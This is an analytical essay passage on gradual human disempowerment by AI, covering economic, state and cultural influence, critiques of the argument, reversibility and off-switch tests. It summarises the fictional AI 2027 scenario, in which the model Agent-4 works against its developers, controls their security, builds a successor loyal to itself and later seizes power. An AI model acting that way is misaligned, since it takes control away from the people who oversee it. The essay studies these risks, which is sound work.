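5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one can cause losses in the others.
6. If several systems drifted far enough together, people could no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and might eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

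Premise 3 is conditional, so the argument also needs AI to replace most human work. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to force firms to make this change, though it does so less reliably than they suggest. They give other reasons too. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people but not for software. And if people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, the shortage of trained people will speed up the replacement.

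Premise 6 leaves open whether people could ever regain their influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if every realistic means of restoring that influence is also gone.

### Being asked and being needed

The regional bank's 120 loan officers had both kinds of influence. They could use explicit influence deliberately, by voting, moving their savings to a rival or going on strike. They also had influence they never had to exercise, because the bank could not lend without them. It therefore paid them enough to live in the valley and hesitated to tell them to foreclose on half a village. Once agents do the lending, the bank no longer has those reasons for restraint.

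Explicit influence often depends on implicit influence. A strike works only against an employer who needs the strikers, and a boycott needs customers with money, which most people earn by working. The right to vote doesn't depend on work in this way, since a retired officer's vote counts as much as a working officer's. Much of the argument depends on whether votes would still influence the state once it no longer needed the voters' work.

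Kulveit and colleagues think that implicit influence may matter more than explicit influence, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it. The claim is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can measure how an economy behaves without human workers. The evidence has to come from partial cases, such as states that rely on oil revenue.

### The economy

People can reliably buy coffee because farmers, roasters, drivers and baristas all want to be paid, and their pay lets them buy things in turn. The economy serves people mainly because people do most of the work and most of the buying. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States.

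Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to decide what to calculate. AI can increasingly do both. If it did nearly everything more cheaply, most people would lose their wages and, unless somebody replaced that income, their influence as customers. They would also lose the power to hold back an industry by refusing to work in it. An industry that struggles to recruit because people find it shameful could use AI instead.

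AI would take over decisions as well as labour, including which suppliers a firm uses, whom it hires and where it invests. Premise 4 matters here. A lender that earns more from late fees than from interest already has a reason to seek out customers who will pay late. A human loan officer may be ashamed to do this or bad at it, but an AI agent with the customers' spending records could do it well. Sharma and colleagues describe a milder way society could lose influence. If people who rely heavily on AI produce work that no longer reflects their own values, but outcompete people who work without it, more and more of the economy's important work will reflect values that nobody chose.

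### Richer, with less say

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off or get richer while their share of economic influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy.

Suppose an economy has 100 units of income a year. People receive 90 and spend them as they like. The other 10 go to firms run by AI systems, which spend them on chips, electricity and buildings for more AI. The whole economy grows by 10% a year, but people's income grows by 3%.

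| Year | Total income | People's income | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| 10 | 259 | 121 | 47% |
| 20 | 673 | 163 | 24% |
| 30 | 1,745 | 218 | 12.5% |

After *t* years, people's share is 0.9 × (1.03/1.10)^*t*. By year 30 they are 2.4 times as rich as at the start but direct only an eighth of all spending. Growth and household incomes would both look healthy throughout. Kulveit and colleagues would still call this an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct most of the world's resources to ends they chose. Someone who cares mainly about living standards might reasonably disagree.

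The same economy can also produce absolute disempowerment, because the supply of some resources is fixed. If people and AI-run firms each spend the same fraction of their income on land, people's share of the land will equal their share of income. If people need 30% of the land to grow their food, they will run short in year 17, even though their income, measured in factory-made goods, will have risen by about 65%.

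The land example assumes a lot. AI-run firms may want little farmland, and farmers may learn to grow more on each hectare. People who own their land can also refuse to sell it, or demand a high price, as long as the courts protect their title. So whether relative disempowerment becomes absolute depends heavily on whether the state protects property rights.

### The state

A state needs people to pay its taxes, staff its police and army, and write and apply its laws. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence has made states more responsive to their citizens. Governments that needed skilled workers and willing soldiers built schools and extended political rights. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education under authoritarian rule and became democracies within about two generations.

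Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders. During the Moscow coup of August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. An army of drones would probably have obeyed. AI officials would also appeal to a ruler because they would not take bribes or build a following of their own.

In relative disempowerment, such a state might serve its citizens fairly well, with less crime, less petty corruption and faster services. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law meant, so parliament would keep little more than its formal authority. In absolute disempowerment, the state would pursue its own survival and treat citizens as a nuisance or a threat, and they could no longer resist it through strikes, tax revolts or mutinies.

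Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI firms paid most of the taxes, more states could come to resemble "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. A government that does not need to tax its citizens can ignore more of what they want, and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

### Culture

Culture here means beliefs, habits, values, art and media. Kulveit and colleagues treat these as variants that compete to spread, either by helping people or by exploiting human weaknesses. Until now every variant has depended on people to survive and spread, which has limited how harmful it could be. Groups that adopt ruinous ideas tend to shrink or lose out to other groups, and the ideas usually decline with them. The Shakers, for example, an American sect that forbade its members to have children, dwindled from several thousand to a handful.

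AI can now write text, recommend content and answer questions, and it could become a large part of the audience too. Ideas could then spread because machines reproduce them easily. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile persona that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and all this text became training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that even a model from another company, Llama 3.1 405B, would adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but the case shows that a pattern can spread between AI systems partly through what people write about it.

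AI could also speed up cultural change. Societies took decades to learn to handle email spam and addictive social media, and they might have much less time to learn about persuasive bots or AI partners.

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate relative cultural disempowerment with the example of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal within the countries they live in. Human culture as a whole might flourish in the same way while having little effect on the content of most of the world's media. Under absolute disempowerment, people could no longer understand or benefit from most culture, and an ideology that harmed its human followers could keep spreading after those followers were gone.

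### When one system has to rescue another

People could use one system to repair a loss in another. For example, parliament could tax AI-run firms and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why such repairs may fail.

The first is that influence between systems works in both directions. Firms lobby the states that regulate them. The tobacco industry used its profits for decades to shape policy and public attitudes. Suppose that people and AI-run firms in the economy above each spend a thousandth of their income on politics. At the start, people outspend the firms nine to one. Thirty years later, the firms outspend people seven to one, even though people's political spending has more than doubled. Money does not buy laws in proportion to the amount spent, but people would become less able to get the tax passed as their need for it grew.

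Using one social system to protect human influence in another can also shift the burden to the system that intervenes. Citizens who live on state payments have less leverage over the state, which gains leverage over them. If parliament protects people from manipulative AI media by deciding what the media may publish, it gains power over what voters know. Giving voters more direct power over parliament would help with that, but would leave the state more exposed to AI's influence on public opinion.

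The same incentives also operate across society at the same time. Companies want lighter regulation, governments want to keep up with rival governments, and some people with AI partners want others to stop disapproving. Their efforts can add up without anyone coordinating them.

Commenters on *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* discuss a "shell game" in which each specialist expects some other system to solve the problem. An economist may assume that the state will redistribute income, while a political scientist assumes that a healthy economy will keep citizens powerful. Both could be right about their own field, but the problem could remain unsolved because each relies on the other's system to solve it.

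### Two earlier versions

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) described a slow catastrophe in which AI makes society much better at reaching goals it can measure than goals it cannot. Police forces would reduce reported crime rather than actual crime, and investors would increase their wealth on paper rather than their control over resources. People could correct these measures until doing so became too complex for human reasoning. Christiano presented this as a result of failing to make AI do what people intend, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think it could happen even if each AI system follows its instructions.

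*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes a hypothetical "production web". Companies automate their management to keep up with competitors, then trade mostly with other automated companies because people are too slow. Prices fall and goods are plentiful, but the companies' boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it. Eventually the web uses up resources that people need but machines don't. Critch told the story several times with different jobs automated first, and the outcome was the same each time because competitive pressure drove it, regardless of who took each step. On this view, fixing or shutting down one company would achieve little.

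### Would loyal AI preserve people's influence?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson disputes Premise 3's assumption that people lose influence when AI takes over their work and decisions. He argues that handing decisions to AI systems that faithfully serve people could increase people's effective control, and that truthful assistants would warn users who were losing power. He thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand over control to such systems, since human decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent.

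The best reply is that loyal AI strengthens whoever it serves, and most powerful AI systems will probably work for firms and governments. The bank's agents can be perfectly loyal to the bank and still refuse a sound farm loan, because the farmer is not their user.

Davidson proposes giving everyone an AI delegate to represent their political interests, and Kulveit and colleagues include the same idea among their proposals. A delegate could read every bill and tell a farmer which ones to oppose, but it could not give the farmer any bargaining power. Delegates would help a great deal if votes alone are enough to preserve people's influence, but much less if people also need the ability to strike and a government that depends on their taxes.

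Davidson also doubts that AI could stay slightly disloyal for long. He argues that laboratories would set millions of AI systems to work on making AI more loyal. Those systems would either be loyal enough to succeed or sabotage the work, and sabotage would be an ordinary AI takeover rather than a gradual one. This is a fair point about disloyalty caused by technical flaws, but it doesn't apply to AI that is loyal to a tobacco company.

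The strongest case against Davidson's view may be a scenario that Davidson wrote. In it, about 20 companies develop frontier AI, and hundreds of others adapt and sell their models. People buy AI that flatters them and gives them an edge over their neighbours, and they avoid AI that tells them humanity is losing control. They come to believe things that justify these choices, for example that an AI's own projects are as good a use of resources as anyone's. Careful people invest more slowly, so their share of the economy shrinks. Truthful AI is on sale throughout, but too few people want it. Davidson found this argument more convincing than expected, but still guesses that loyal AI leaving all humans powerless is about ten times less likely than either AI causing extreme concentration of power or disloyal AI causing a catastrophe.

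### Could ownership and taxes replace wages?

People can lose their wages and still have an income. Davidson points out that if AI earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI did earn wages, people could tax those wages at more than 50%. In year 30 of the invented economy, a 50% tax on the AI-run firms would give people another 763 units and raise their share of income from 12.5% to 56%.

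*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes one such tax. A token is a small chunk of text, and AI companies usually charge by the number of tokens a model processes. The tax would add a percentage, such as 10%, to a consumer's bill. Governments would collect it where people use the AI, so countries without AI laboratories would get revenue too, and companies would gain less by moving their profits to tax havens. But the tax would not apply to business use, so it would raise little from AI-run firms that buy mainly from one another. Irwin and colleagues limit their case to an economy in which people are still the main consumers, so their tax could help to replace lost wages but would have much less effect on spending that AI directs.

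In the invented economy, people could own every share in the AI-run firms and still have no say in what the firms did. Similarly, the British tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has no say in how the government spends the money. Christiano imagined investors whose advisers manipulate them into believing their money has had an effect. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* adds a seventh premise to the argument, that competition will push owners to let AI systems act on their own.

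That reply is good but incomplete. Davidson notes that competition gives an owner a reason to stop supervising an AI, but no reason to give it the profits. An owner who never interferes can still collect and spend them. English kings fought a civil war over who controlled the country, and Charles I was beheaded at the end of it, so they did not lose their revenues through inattention.

The objection therefore works much better for people who own a lot of capital than for the bank's former loan officers, who own a house and a pension. Even large owners may lose their position, and Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and still lost ground to entrepreneurs. Everyone else would depend on the tax, and so on a state that no longer needed them. Irwin and colleagues conclude that governments should pass such taxes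 early, before they lose the incentive to do so. That makes sense in the invented economy too, where people have most of the money in year 0 and could write the tax into law before they needed it, although a later parliament could still repeal it.

### Oil states and pensioners

The comparison with oil states supports premises 2 and 3, that governments serve people partly because they need them and would serve them less if that need went away. The comparison is imperfect, because Norway was an established democracy when it began pumping oil in the 1970s and it remained one. This suggests that it matters whether democracy comes before the oil wealth, and most rich countries would enter an AI economy with working elections.

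Irwin and colleagues exaggerate when they write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries whose governments have spent oil money on services, subsidies and public jobs, while giving citizens little say in how the country is run. The experience of these citizens fits relative disempowerment much better than absolute disempowerment.

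The comparison with oil states understates the danger in one respect, because an oil state still needs human soldiers, police and clerks, and an AI-run state might not. But it may also overstate the danger. Oil states sell mainly to foreigners, while AI firms may still need their own country's citizens as customers, though that helps only if the citizens have money to spend.

Mowshowitz accepts the overall argument but doubts that governments listen to people because of the taxes they pay, since many people who pay little income tax can vote. Mowshowitz puts more weight on the threat that people will rebel or stop working. If that is right, the oil states are weaker evidence about taxes, but AI replacing human soldiers and workers matters even more.

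Pensioners may be a better test. One commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* asks why modern economies support so many people who do not take part in them. Retired people do little paid work and cannot strike, yet many democracies protect their pensions carefully. This is good evidence that votes can protect people who do not work. The usual reply is that working people have parents and expect to grow old themselves, so pensioners benefit from other people's leverage. Both explanations are probably true, and no country has run a pension system without a working population.

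### Would culture correct itself?

Davidson argues that if people keep most of the money, they will decide what culture AI produces, because they will be its paying audience. Davidson also argues that people whom AI exploits would visibly do badly, and that others would copy those who were flourishing.

Kulveit and colleagues can answer that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it. People who grow up with AI-made media may pay for whatever those media have led them to like. Copying successful people also takes time. Researchers had strong evidence in 1950 that smoking caused lung cancer, but smoking among Americans kept rising for over a decade. It did eventually fall, so the correction Davidson describes is real, but it is much less certain that it could keep up with media that improve every few months.

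### Jedlička's missing half of the feedback

All these replies still treat people as passive while they lose their jobs and their influence. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes this the main criticism of Kulveit and colleagues, and of a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which smaller AI harms accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička argues that both include only reinforcing feedback, in which one loss leads to another, and leave out feedback that would slow or reverse the losses. Both borrow from theories that describe society as a set of interacting systems, which sociologists have long criticised for neglecting conflict and human choice. Jedlička sees the result as a form of technological determinism, in which people only suffer the consequences of advancing machines.

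Jedlička describes several mechanisms that could change the outcome. One is interpretation, meaning that people respond to what they believe is happening. For example, depositors who wrongly think a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. If enough people come to believe that AI is taking their future, they will act on that belief whether or not it is accurate.

People who lose out to AI may organise against it. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots from 1830. Hollywood writers struck in 2023 partly over the use of AI, and other opponents have gone on hunger strike or tried to poison training data. Jedlička notes that AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. Society could split between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and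 profits depend on AI, and a movement of people who have lost work or freedom to it.

Countries would also diverge. The European Union has strong traditions of labour protection and social insurance, China's Communist Party can control both AI and what the public hears about it, and the United States has relied more on voluntary rules. Early choices can last, as when an 1846 law largely settled Britain's railway gauge. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be what Kulveit and colleagues call "global and permanent".

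In private life, some people could become attached to AI companions and defend them, while others could feel restricted by AI and rebel, a response psychologists call reactance.

Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which people's response to expected AI becomes strong enough to redirect AI. This could come before any technical breakthrough and might prevent it. The employees who asked Washington in July 2026 for tools to pace AI development were responding to expected AI, though they have had very little effect on its direction so far.

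The critique is right that a scenario without resistance is missing something important, just as Sahoo's model of institutional decline lacked a term for recovery. But the critique is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss protest and revolution. They argue that AI surveillance and automated forces could make both ineffective, and that countries that held back would be overtaken by others. Christiano had also expected populist demands for reform, but thought they would be badly aimed.

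A small model shows where the two sides really disagree. Let *L* be the share of their influence that people have lost, and suppose that losses feed on themselves, adding *aL*(1 − *L*) each year. If resistance wins back *bL* each year, the loss stops growing at

*L* = 1 − *b*/*a*

With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, people lose two-thirds of their influence and keep the rest. If *b* is larger than *a*, they recover all of it. This is roughly Jedlička's picture, in which many outcomes are possible and countries with different values of *b* reach different ones.

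But people need influence to resist. If they resist less effectively as they lose influence, they win back only *bL*(1 − *L*) each year, and the yearly change becomes (*a* − *b*)*L*(1 − *L*). No partial loss of influence is then stable. People eventually lose all their influence if *a* is larger than *b*, even slightly, and recover all of it if *a* is smaller. Nobody has measured either number, so the model cannot be used to predict which will happen. But adding resistance to the scenario is not enough to refute it, because the outcome depends on whether people can still resist after they have stopped being needed.

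History supports Jedlička on this point less than it first seems to. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and soldiers put down the Luddites. According to Irwin and colleagues, real wages stagnated from 1790 to 1830 while output per worker rose quickly. British workers did better later in the century, when they had unions and, increasingly, votes, but by then factories depended on them. The Hollywood writers won limits on AI because studios still needed people to write scripts. In Belarus in 2020, huge crowds protested against a disputed election, but the president stayed in power because the security forces remained loyal to him.

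So the successful movements mostly had the kind of leverage that AI would reduce. This supports acting early, while people still have that leverage. Jedlička's point about anticipation is strongest here, because people can object before they become powerless.

Jedlička concedes that governments may suppress revolts and come out stronger, and that past success at correcting course does not guarantee that societies could do it against AI more intelligent than people. Jedlička also accepts that events might follow the gradual scenario for years before unrest broke out. The paper widens the range of possible futures considered but gives no method for telling which is likely.

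The critique's point about national differences may be its most useful. Chin and colleagues argue that humanity has been resilient because its parts fail in different ways and at different times. If Europe kept human officials and America did not, each could learn from the other's mistakes. That protection would weaken if both ran their ministries on the same three or four models, or if the side that kept its officials fell so far behind that it had to replace them with AI.

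### Which premises are weakest

The weakest premise is the last one, that people in general would lose the ability to command resources. Kulveit and colleagues explain well why a state might stop responding to most of its citizens, but much less well why presidents, generals and the owners of AI companies would also lose power. These people are few enough to negotiate with each other, and they could afford the best advice. They might still fail to agree, as AI laboratories have so far failed to agree to slow down, but the argument would then depend on rivalry between a few powerful people, which needs separate evidence.

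Premise 3 is the next weakest, because it assumes that votes and legal rights would lose much of their force once people's work no longer gave them much influence. Norway and the pensioners are evidence against this. The oil monarchies support it only in part, since most of them never had competitive elections to lose. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a career-advice profile, describes the likelihood of any of these scenarios as very uncertain, which seems right for the full argument.

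It is easier to defend the narrower claim that most people could lose most of their influence over the economy and the state while a minority kept theirs, and that average incomes could rise throughout. For this to happen, AI would have to replace most paid work, and voters would have to wait until they had little left to bargain with before trying to secure an income and a say that did not depend on that work. It could happen without AI disobeying anyone or the powerful losing their power.

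## Reversibility: how the loss could unfold and when it would become permanent

How bad a loss of control would be depends largely on whether people could reverse it. People who lose influence sometimes get it back. Poland, for example, disappeared from the map in 1795 and returned in 1918.

Reversibility is the practical ability to undo an arrangement, or replace it with another that people control, in time for it to matter and without unacceptable losses. An organisation that relies on AI but could stop within days and lose little is only temporarily dependent, as Klarna roughly was when it brought back human agents. Reversal is harder if it means giving up something the organisation badly wants, such as a year's profit. An organisation is locked in when the means of reversing an arrangement are gone or would require too great a sacrifice to use. The regional bank was locked in once restoring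 its old process would have meant hardly lending for four years. Jedlička lists sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate with others among the usual causes of lock-in, so people can be stuck with a technology that was never the best one.

Some writers use "irreversible" in a weaker sense, for a change that a firm could undo but has no reason to. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) proves that once AI does a job more cheaply than a person, allowing for risk, a cost-minimising firm will not give the job back. The proof assumes that switching costs almost nothing and that the rules and the cost of human work stay the same. A new law could give the firm a reason to return the job to a person.

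A single decision can also become irreversible while the arrangement behind it is still easy to change, as when a builder spends a loan instalment before the bank's committee meets. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) suggests studying whether lending decisions become irreversible before anyone has properly reviewed the loan.

### Influence now and the risk of losing it for good

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes between people's current influence, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong), and the probability that they will avoid losing influence permanently, given a hazardous process such as widespread delegation to AI. A patient under a general anaesthetic has no influence for two hours but will almost certainly regain it. In the years when the bank's loan officers are leaving, its board still gets whatever it asks for, but its chance of keeping that influence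 is falling.

Neither quantity shows that a loss is already permanent, and nor does a failure to recover by some date. In 1900 Poland had been without a state for 105 years, but it regained one in 1918. Nobody has a scale for the first quantity or data for the second, so the distinction helps keep two claims separate but can't be used for calculations.

### A switch the bank cannot afford to use

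An off-switch is enough only if people can spot the danger in time, trace it to something they can reach, and stop it without causing a worse problem. The bank's difficulty is the last of these. A simple test is to compare *E*, how long the bank can endure without its agents, with *R*, how long it needs to replace them. Its right to switch off is usable only if

*E* ≥ *R*

Suppose the agents now also renew overdrafts and release building instalments. After two days without the agents, shops cannot pay their suppliers and customers start moving their accounts. The bank can survive for two days, but its 12 remaining officers would need at least two years to train enough newcomers, so in practice it cannot use its contractual right to switch the agents off.

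| What the bank has prepared | Can endure | Needs to replace the agents | Can it switch off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 days | 2 years | No |
| Automatic renewal of existing credit | 60 days | 2 years | No |
| 108 branch staff who practise lending | 2 days | 5 days | No |
| Automatic renewal and practised staff | 60 days | 5 days | Yes |
| Another company's model on standby | 2 days | 1 day | Yes, unless it shares the fault |

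Renewing credit automatically would keep some failing firms in business, but it would give the bank time to move staff who are practised at deciding loans out of their usual jobs. If each of the 108 spent one month a year deciding loans, the bank would pay for the equivalent of nine full-time posts. At €70,000 each, that is €630,000 a year, or €10.50 per application, and a twelfth of what it saved by cutting 108 officers. The bank could set this up most cheaply by moving the old officers into other branch jobs before they leave.

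A standby model helps if the laboratory triples its price, but not if both models misread the same tax records or a court orders banks to stop using AI for loans. A fallback has to be independent of whatever has failed. Staff are a fallback too, but they can't assess a farm if only the agents can fetch its records.

The staff also need to practise on the right cases. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which two ways of learning both leave people 68% accurate without AI, but able to cover different failures of the AI, and this difference reverses which division of work is better. The bank should therefore give its staff plenty of practice on the cash-only shops that its agents misjudge. According to the same paper, handing over more work can still be worthwhile if it frees people to learn something more valuable.

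Managers must also be willing to use the fallback. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, recommends that teams keep a register of everything they have delegated, and that people be able to take work back "without friction or stigma". Otherwise, pressure for productivity pushes teams to delegate more work but not to take it back.

The same test applies to whole societies, although the numbers are much harder to find. The three scenarios below show how events could connect, but none has reliable dates or odds.

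### Decades: the last people who know how

Suppose every lender in a country does what the regional bank did. For some years, a bank that regrets the change can hire loan officers from a rival. Then colleges drop their courses in lending, banks store their records in a form that only agents can search, and Parliament requires fraud checks that no person could finish in time. Any one of these changes would be easy enough to undo, but a bank that wanted human lending back would need all of them undone.

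If recruitment stopped in year 0, when the officers' ages were spread evenly from 25 to 65, and officers left only to retire, half would remain after 20 years and a tenth after 36. Training takes two years, so year 38 would be the last in which an officer could start teaching a class and finish before retiring. Only 5% would remain by then, all 63 or older, and the country would need about six years to return to full strength. The agents would still be working and the loans going out, so nothing would look different that year.

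*The enrichment paradox* (2026) describes a model in which people learn by doing tasks themselves and forget as they delegate. Skill can grow back from any level above zero, but once it reaches zero, taking the AI away cannot restore it because people have nothing to build on. At the bank's rate of training, having 3 officers left instead of 12 would add only two years to the recovery, while having none would make it impossible. The model is too strict about that last case if people first worked out the skill without teachers, because they could probably work it out again, slowly, from books and mistakes.

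People might let year 38 pass because delegating still looks worthwhile to each of them. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) adapts the economist Brian Arthur's model of lock-in, in which each new user makes a technology more attractive to the next. Its version divides the quality of a result by the effort it takes. Suppose careful human work gives 95% good decisions for ten hours' effort, a score of 9.5, while delegation takes one hour. If undetected errors and lost skill eventually cut the quality of delegated decisions to 60%, delegation still scores 60, so everybody keeps delegating even though their decisions are worse than before. The ratio exaggerates how readily people trade quality for speed. Patients who knew that a surgeon was right only 60% of the time would not choose that surgeon for a quick operation, but people who delegate may not know how often the resulting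 decisions are wrong.

Eventually people may not want their old role back. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) calls this "preference inversion" and requires three things to be true together: a person prefers to go on delegating, can no longer do the task to the required standard, and plays down or denies the loss. Someone who admits to having forgotten long division does not meet the third condition. The term would apply to a country that had no loan officers and whose people thought they had never needed any.

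Lost skills, changed laws and preference inversion could together make this path permanent. The last practical chance to leave it comes well before year 38, while there are still enough officers to teach and voters can still make lenders pay for the change.

### Months: the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, depicts a similar loss unfolding in less than a year. The leaders of its fictional laboratory, OpenBrain, lose their ability to steer well before AI seizes power at the end of the scenario.

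In the scenario AI 2027, researchers at a fictional company called OpenBrain wake each morning in June 2027 to find that their AI has made a week's worth of progress overnight. When they suggest an experiment, the AI often replies that it tried the idea three weeks ago. In July, rival companies ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but it already has the president's support. By September, 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4 are making a year's progress in algorithms every week. Staff find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, but it also runs the company's computer security, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A whistleblower leaks their memo in October, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using the model. At that speed, Agent-4 would make more than four years of progress if the committee took a month to decide.

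In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 in October to continue. Quick fixes make the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4. By December, senior officials consult this successor for hours a day. The narrator says December was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. The October vote looks more like the last practical chance. People could still have shut the AI down in December, but by then it was making sure the committee saw no reason to.

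The officials would hate to lose their adviser, but they have used it for only a few weeks and could presumably still do their jobs without it. Concentrated force makes the loss permanent on this path. The AI gains control of weapons and robot factories over the next two years, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, so the two endings turn on two members changing their votes. OpenBrain cuts the link through which copies of Agent-4 share thoughts and brings in several dozen outside experts to question the isolated copies. The copies contradict one another, and the company shuts Agent-4 down and restarts the older Agent-3. OpenBrain passes the switch-off test because it kept a working fallback. But it loses its lead, since its next model speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. The government then makes up for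 the lost speed by moving other American companies' computing power to OpenBrain.

*Thoughts on AI 2027*, from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, accepts only the first ending as realistic and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the second. The second does require a leak, a close vote and an AI that contradicts itself, all within weeks. *AI 2027* favours slowing down but does not recommend the rest of that ending as a plan. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, has since argued for spreading the same development over "maybe a decade or so", under a verified agreement between the major powers.

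Speed matters more to this path than the details of the plot. In the scenario, AI has made OpenBrain's overall progress about five times as fast by June 2027. METR estimated a speedup of 1.9 times for Anthropic in autumn 2026, on a somewhat different measure. If the factor stayed near two, a month of deliberation would mean losing about two months of progress, and a committee would have time to ask for more evidence.

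### One crisis after another

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, caused by one superintelligent system, with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions from many AI systems weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) offers the 2010 flash crash as a small precedent, because automated trading took years to spread and the market then collapsed in minutes.

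Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes to fund it. Fake recordings have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens closely. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments struggle to restore order because so few people trust what they hear, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

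Kasirzadeh allows that society may partly recover at times while becoming more fragile overall. One plausible reason is that institutions hand more work to AI in each crisis and take back only some of it afterwards. Suppose that in each crisis a government automates a fifth of the functions people still run, then returns half of these to people afterwards. After seven crises, people would run 48% of what they ran at the start, even though each recovery looked like a return to normal. Governments can also keep emergency powers after a crisis without any AI being involved. Congress passed the Patriot Act weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

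The last practical chance on this path is the calm period after a crisis, when a legislature can decide which emergency measures to end, but nobody would know at the time that it was the last. Kasirzadeh proposes watching for critical thresholds but leaves others to set them.

Emergency laws or armies that no longer need human soldiers could make the handover permanent. Dependence on infrastructure is a more immediate problem, because engineers need both electricity and communications to repair either system. For this reason, grid operators keep some power stations that can start without outside electricity. Those stations might not be enough if restarting the grid also required an AI model in a data centre that had no power.

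Kasirzadeh answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed. But the world economy was larger in 2021 than in 2019, and international cooperation helped to produce the vaccines. Interconnection is therefore a better explanation of why a collapse would spread than of why it would last.

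### Scandals, strikes, elections and accidents

Events could also reverse any of these paths. In *AI 2027*, the scandal over a leaked memo restores control in one ending but not in the other. On the slow path, loan officers could strike in the early years, while the bank still needs them. Voters could also elect a government that requires human review of refused loans, but it might pass the law within months and then find nobody qualified to do the reviews.

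These events give people a reason to take back control, but people also need a way to do it. The British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch managers over shortfalls that came from its faulty accounting software, Horizon. Public anger led Parliament to overturn their convictions in 2024. A year later the Post Office was still using Horizon because the replacement software was not ready.

An accident can push an organisation back towards human control or further into reliance on AI. If a bank's AI agents wrongly foreclosed on two hundred farms, the bank could put staff in charge of farm loans the following week, provided it had people practised in the work. Otherwise, it would probably buy a better model.

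### How the world gave up CFCs

By the 1970s, refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans around the world contained chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs might destroy the ozone layer. Chin recounts that in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to phase them out, and it came into force in 1989. Rich countries had stopped almost all production by 1996. Chin uses the case as a precedent for AI's environmental harm, but it is also good evidence that people can reverse the worldwide use of an entrenched technology, even when its manufacturers object at first.

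Phasing out CFCs was easier because scientists could measure the ozone, a few companies made most of the CFCs, and the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Frontier AI also depends on a few laboratories and chipmakers, but nobody can measure lost human influence the way satellites measure ozone.

The bigger difference is that nobody had to give up refrigeration. Manufacturers switched to other chemicals, and households depended on refrigerators as much as before. For the bank, the equivalent is replacing a bad model with a better one, whereas bringing people back into lending is more like returning to salted meat and ice houses. The case therefore suggests that lock-in to a particular AI system is weaker than people often claim, but it offers little evidence about whether a society could stop relying on AI altogether.

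The reversal was also slow. Fifteen years passed between the warning and the treaty's entry into force, and scientists expect the ozone hole over Antarctica to last until about 2066. A country on the slow path could take fifteen years to act if it started early enough, but the committee in *AI 2027* has about a month.

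## Who would hold power

Governments could phase out CFCs because they had the power to make a few chemical companies stop producing them. A country that wanted to bring people back into lending decisions, or slow down a frontier laboratory, would also need somebody who could give the order and enforce it. Formal authority is a poor guide to who has that power. The regional bank's board, for example, has the authority to cancel its contract with the laboratory but cannot afford to.

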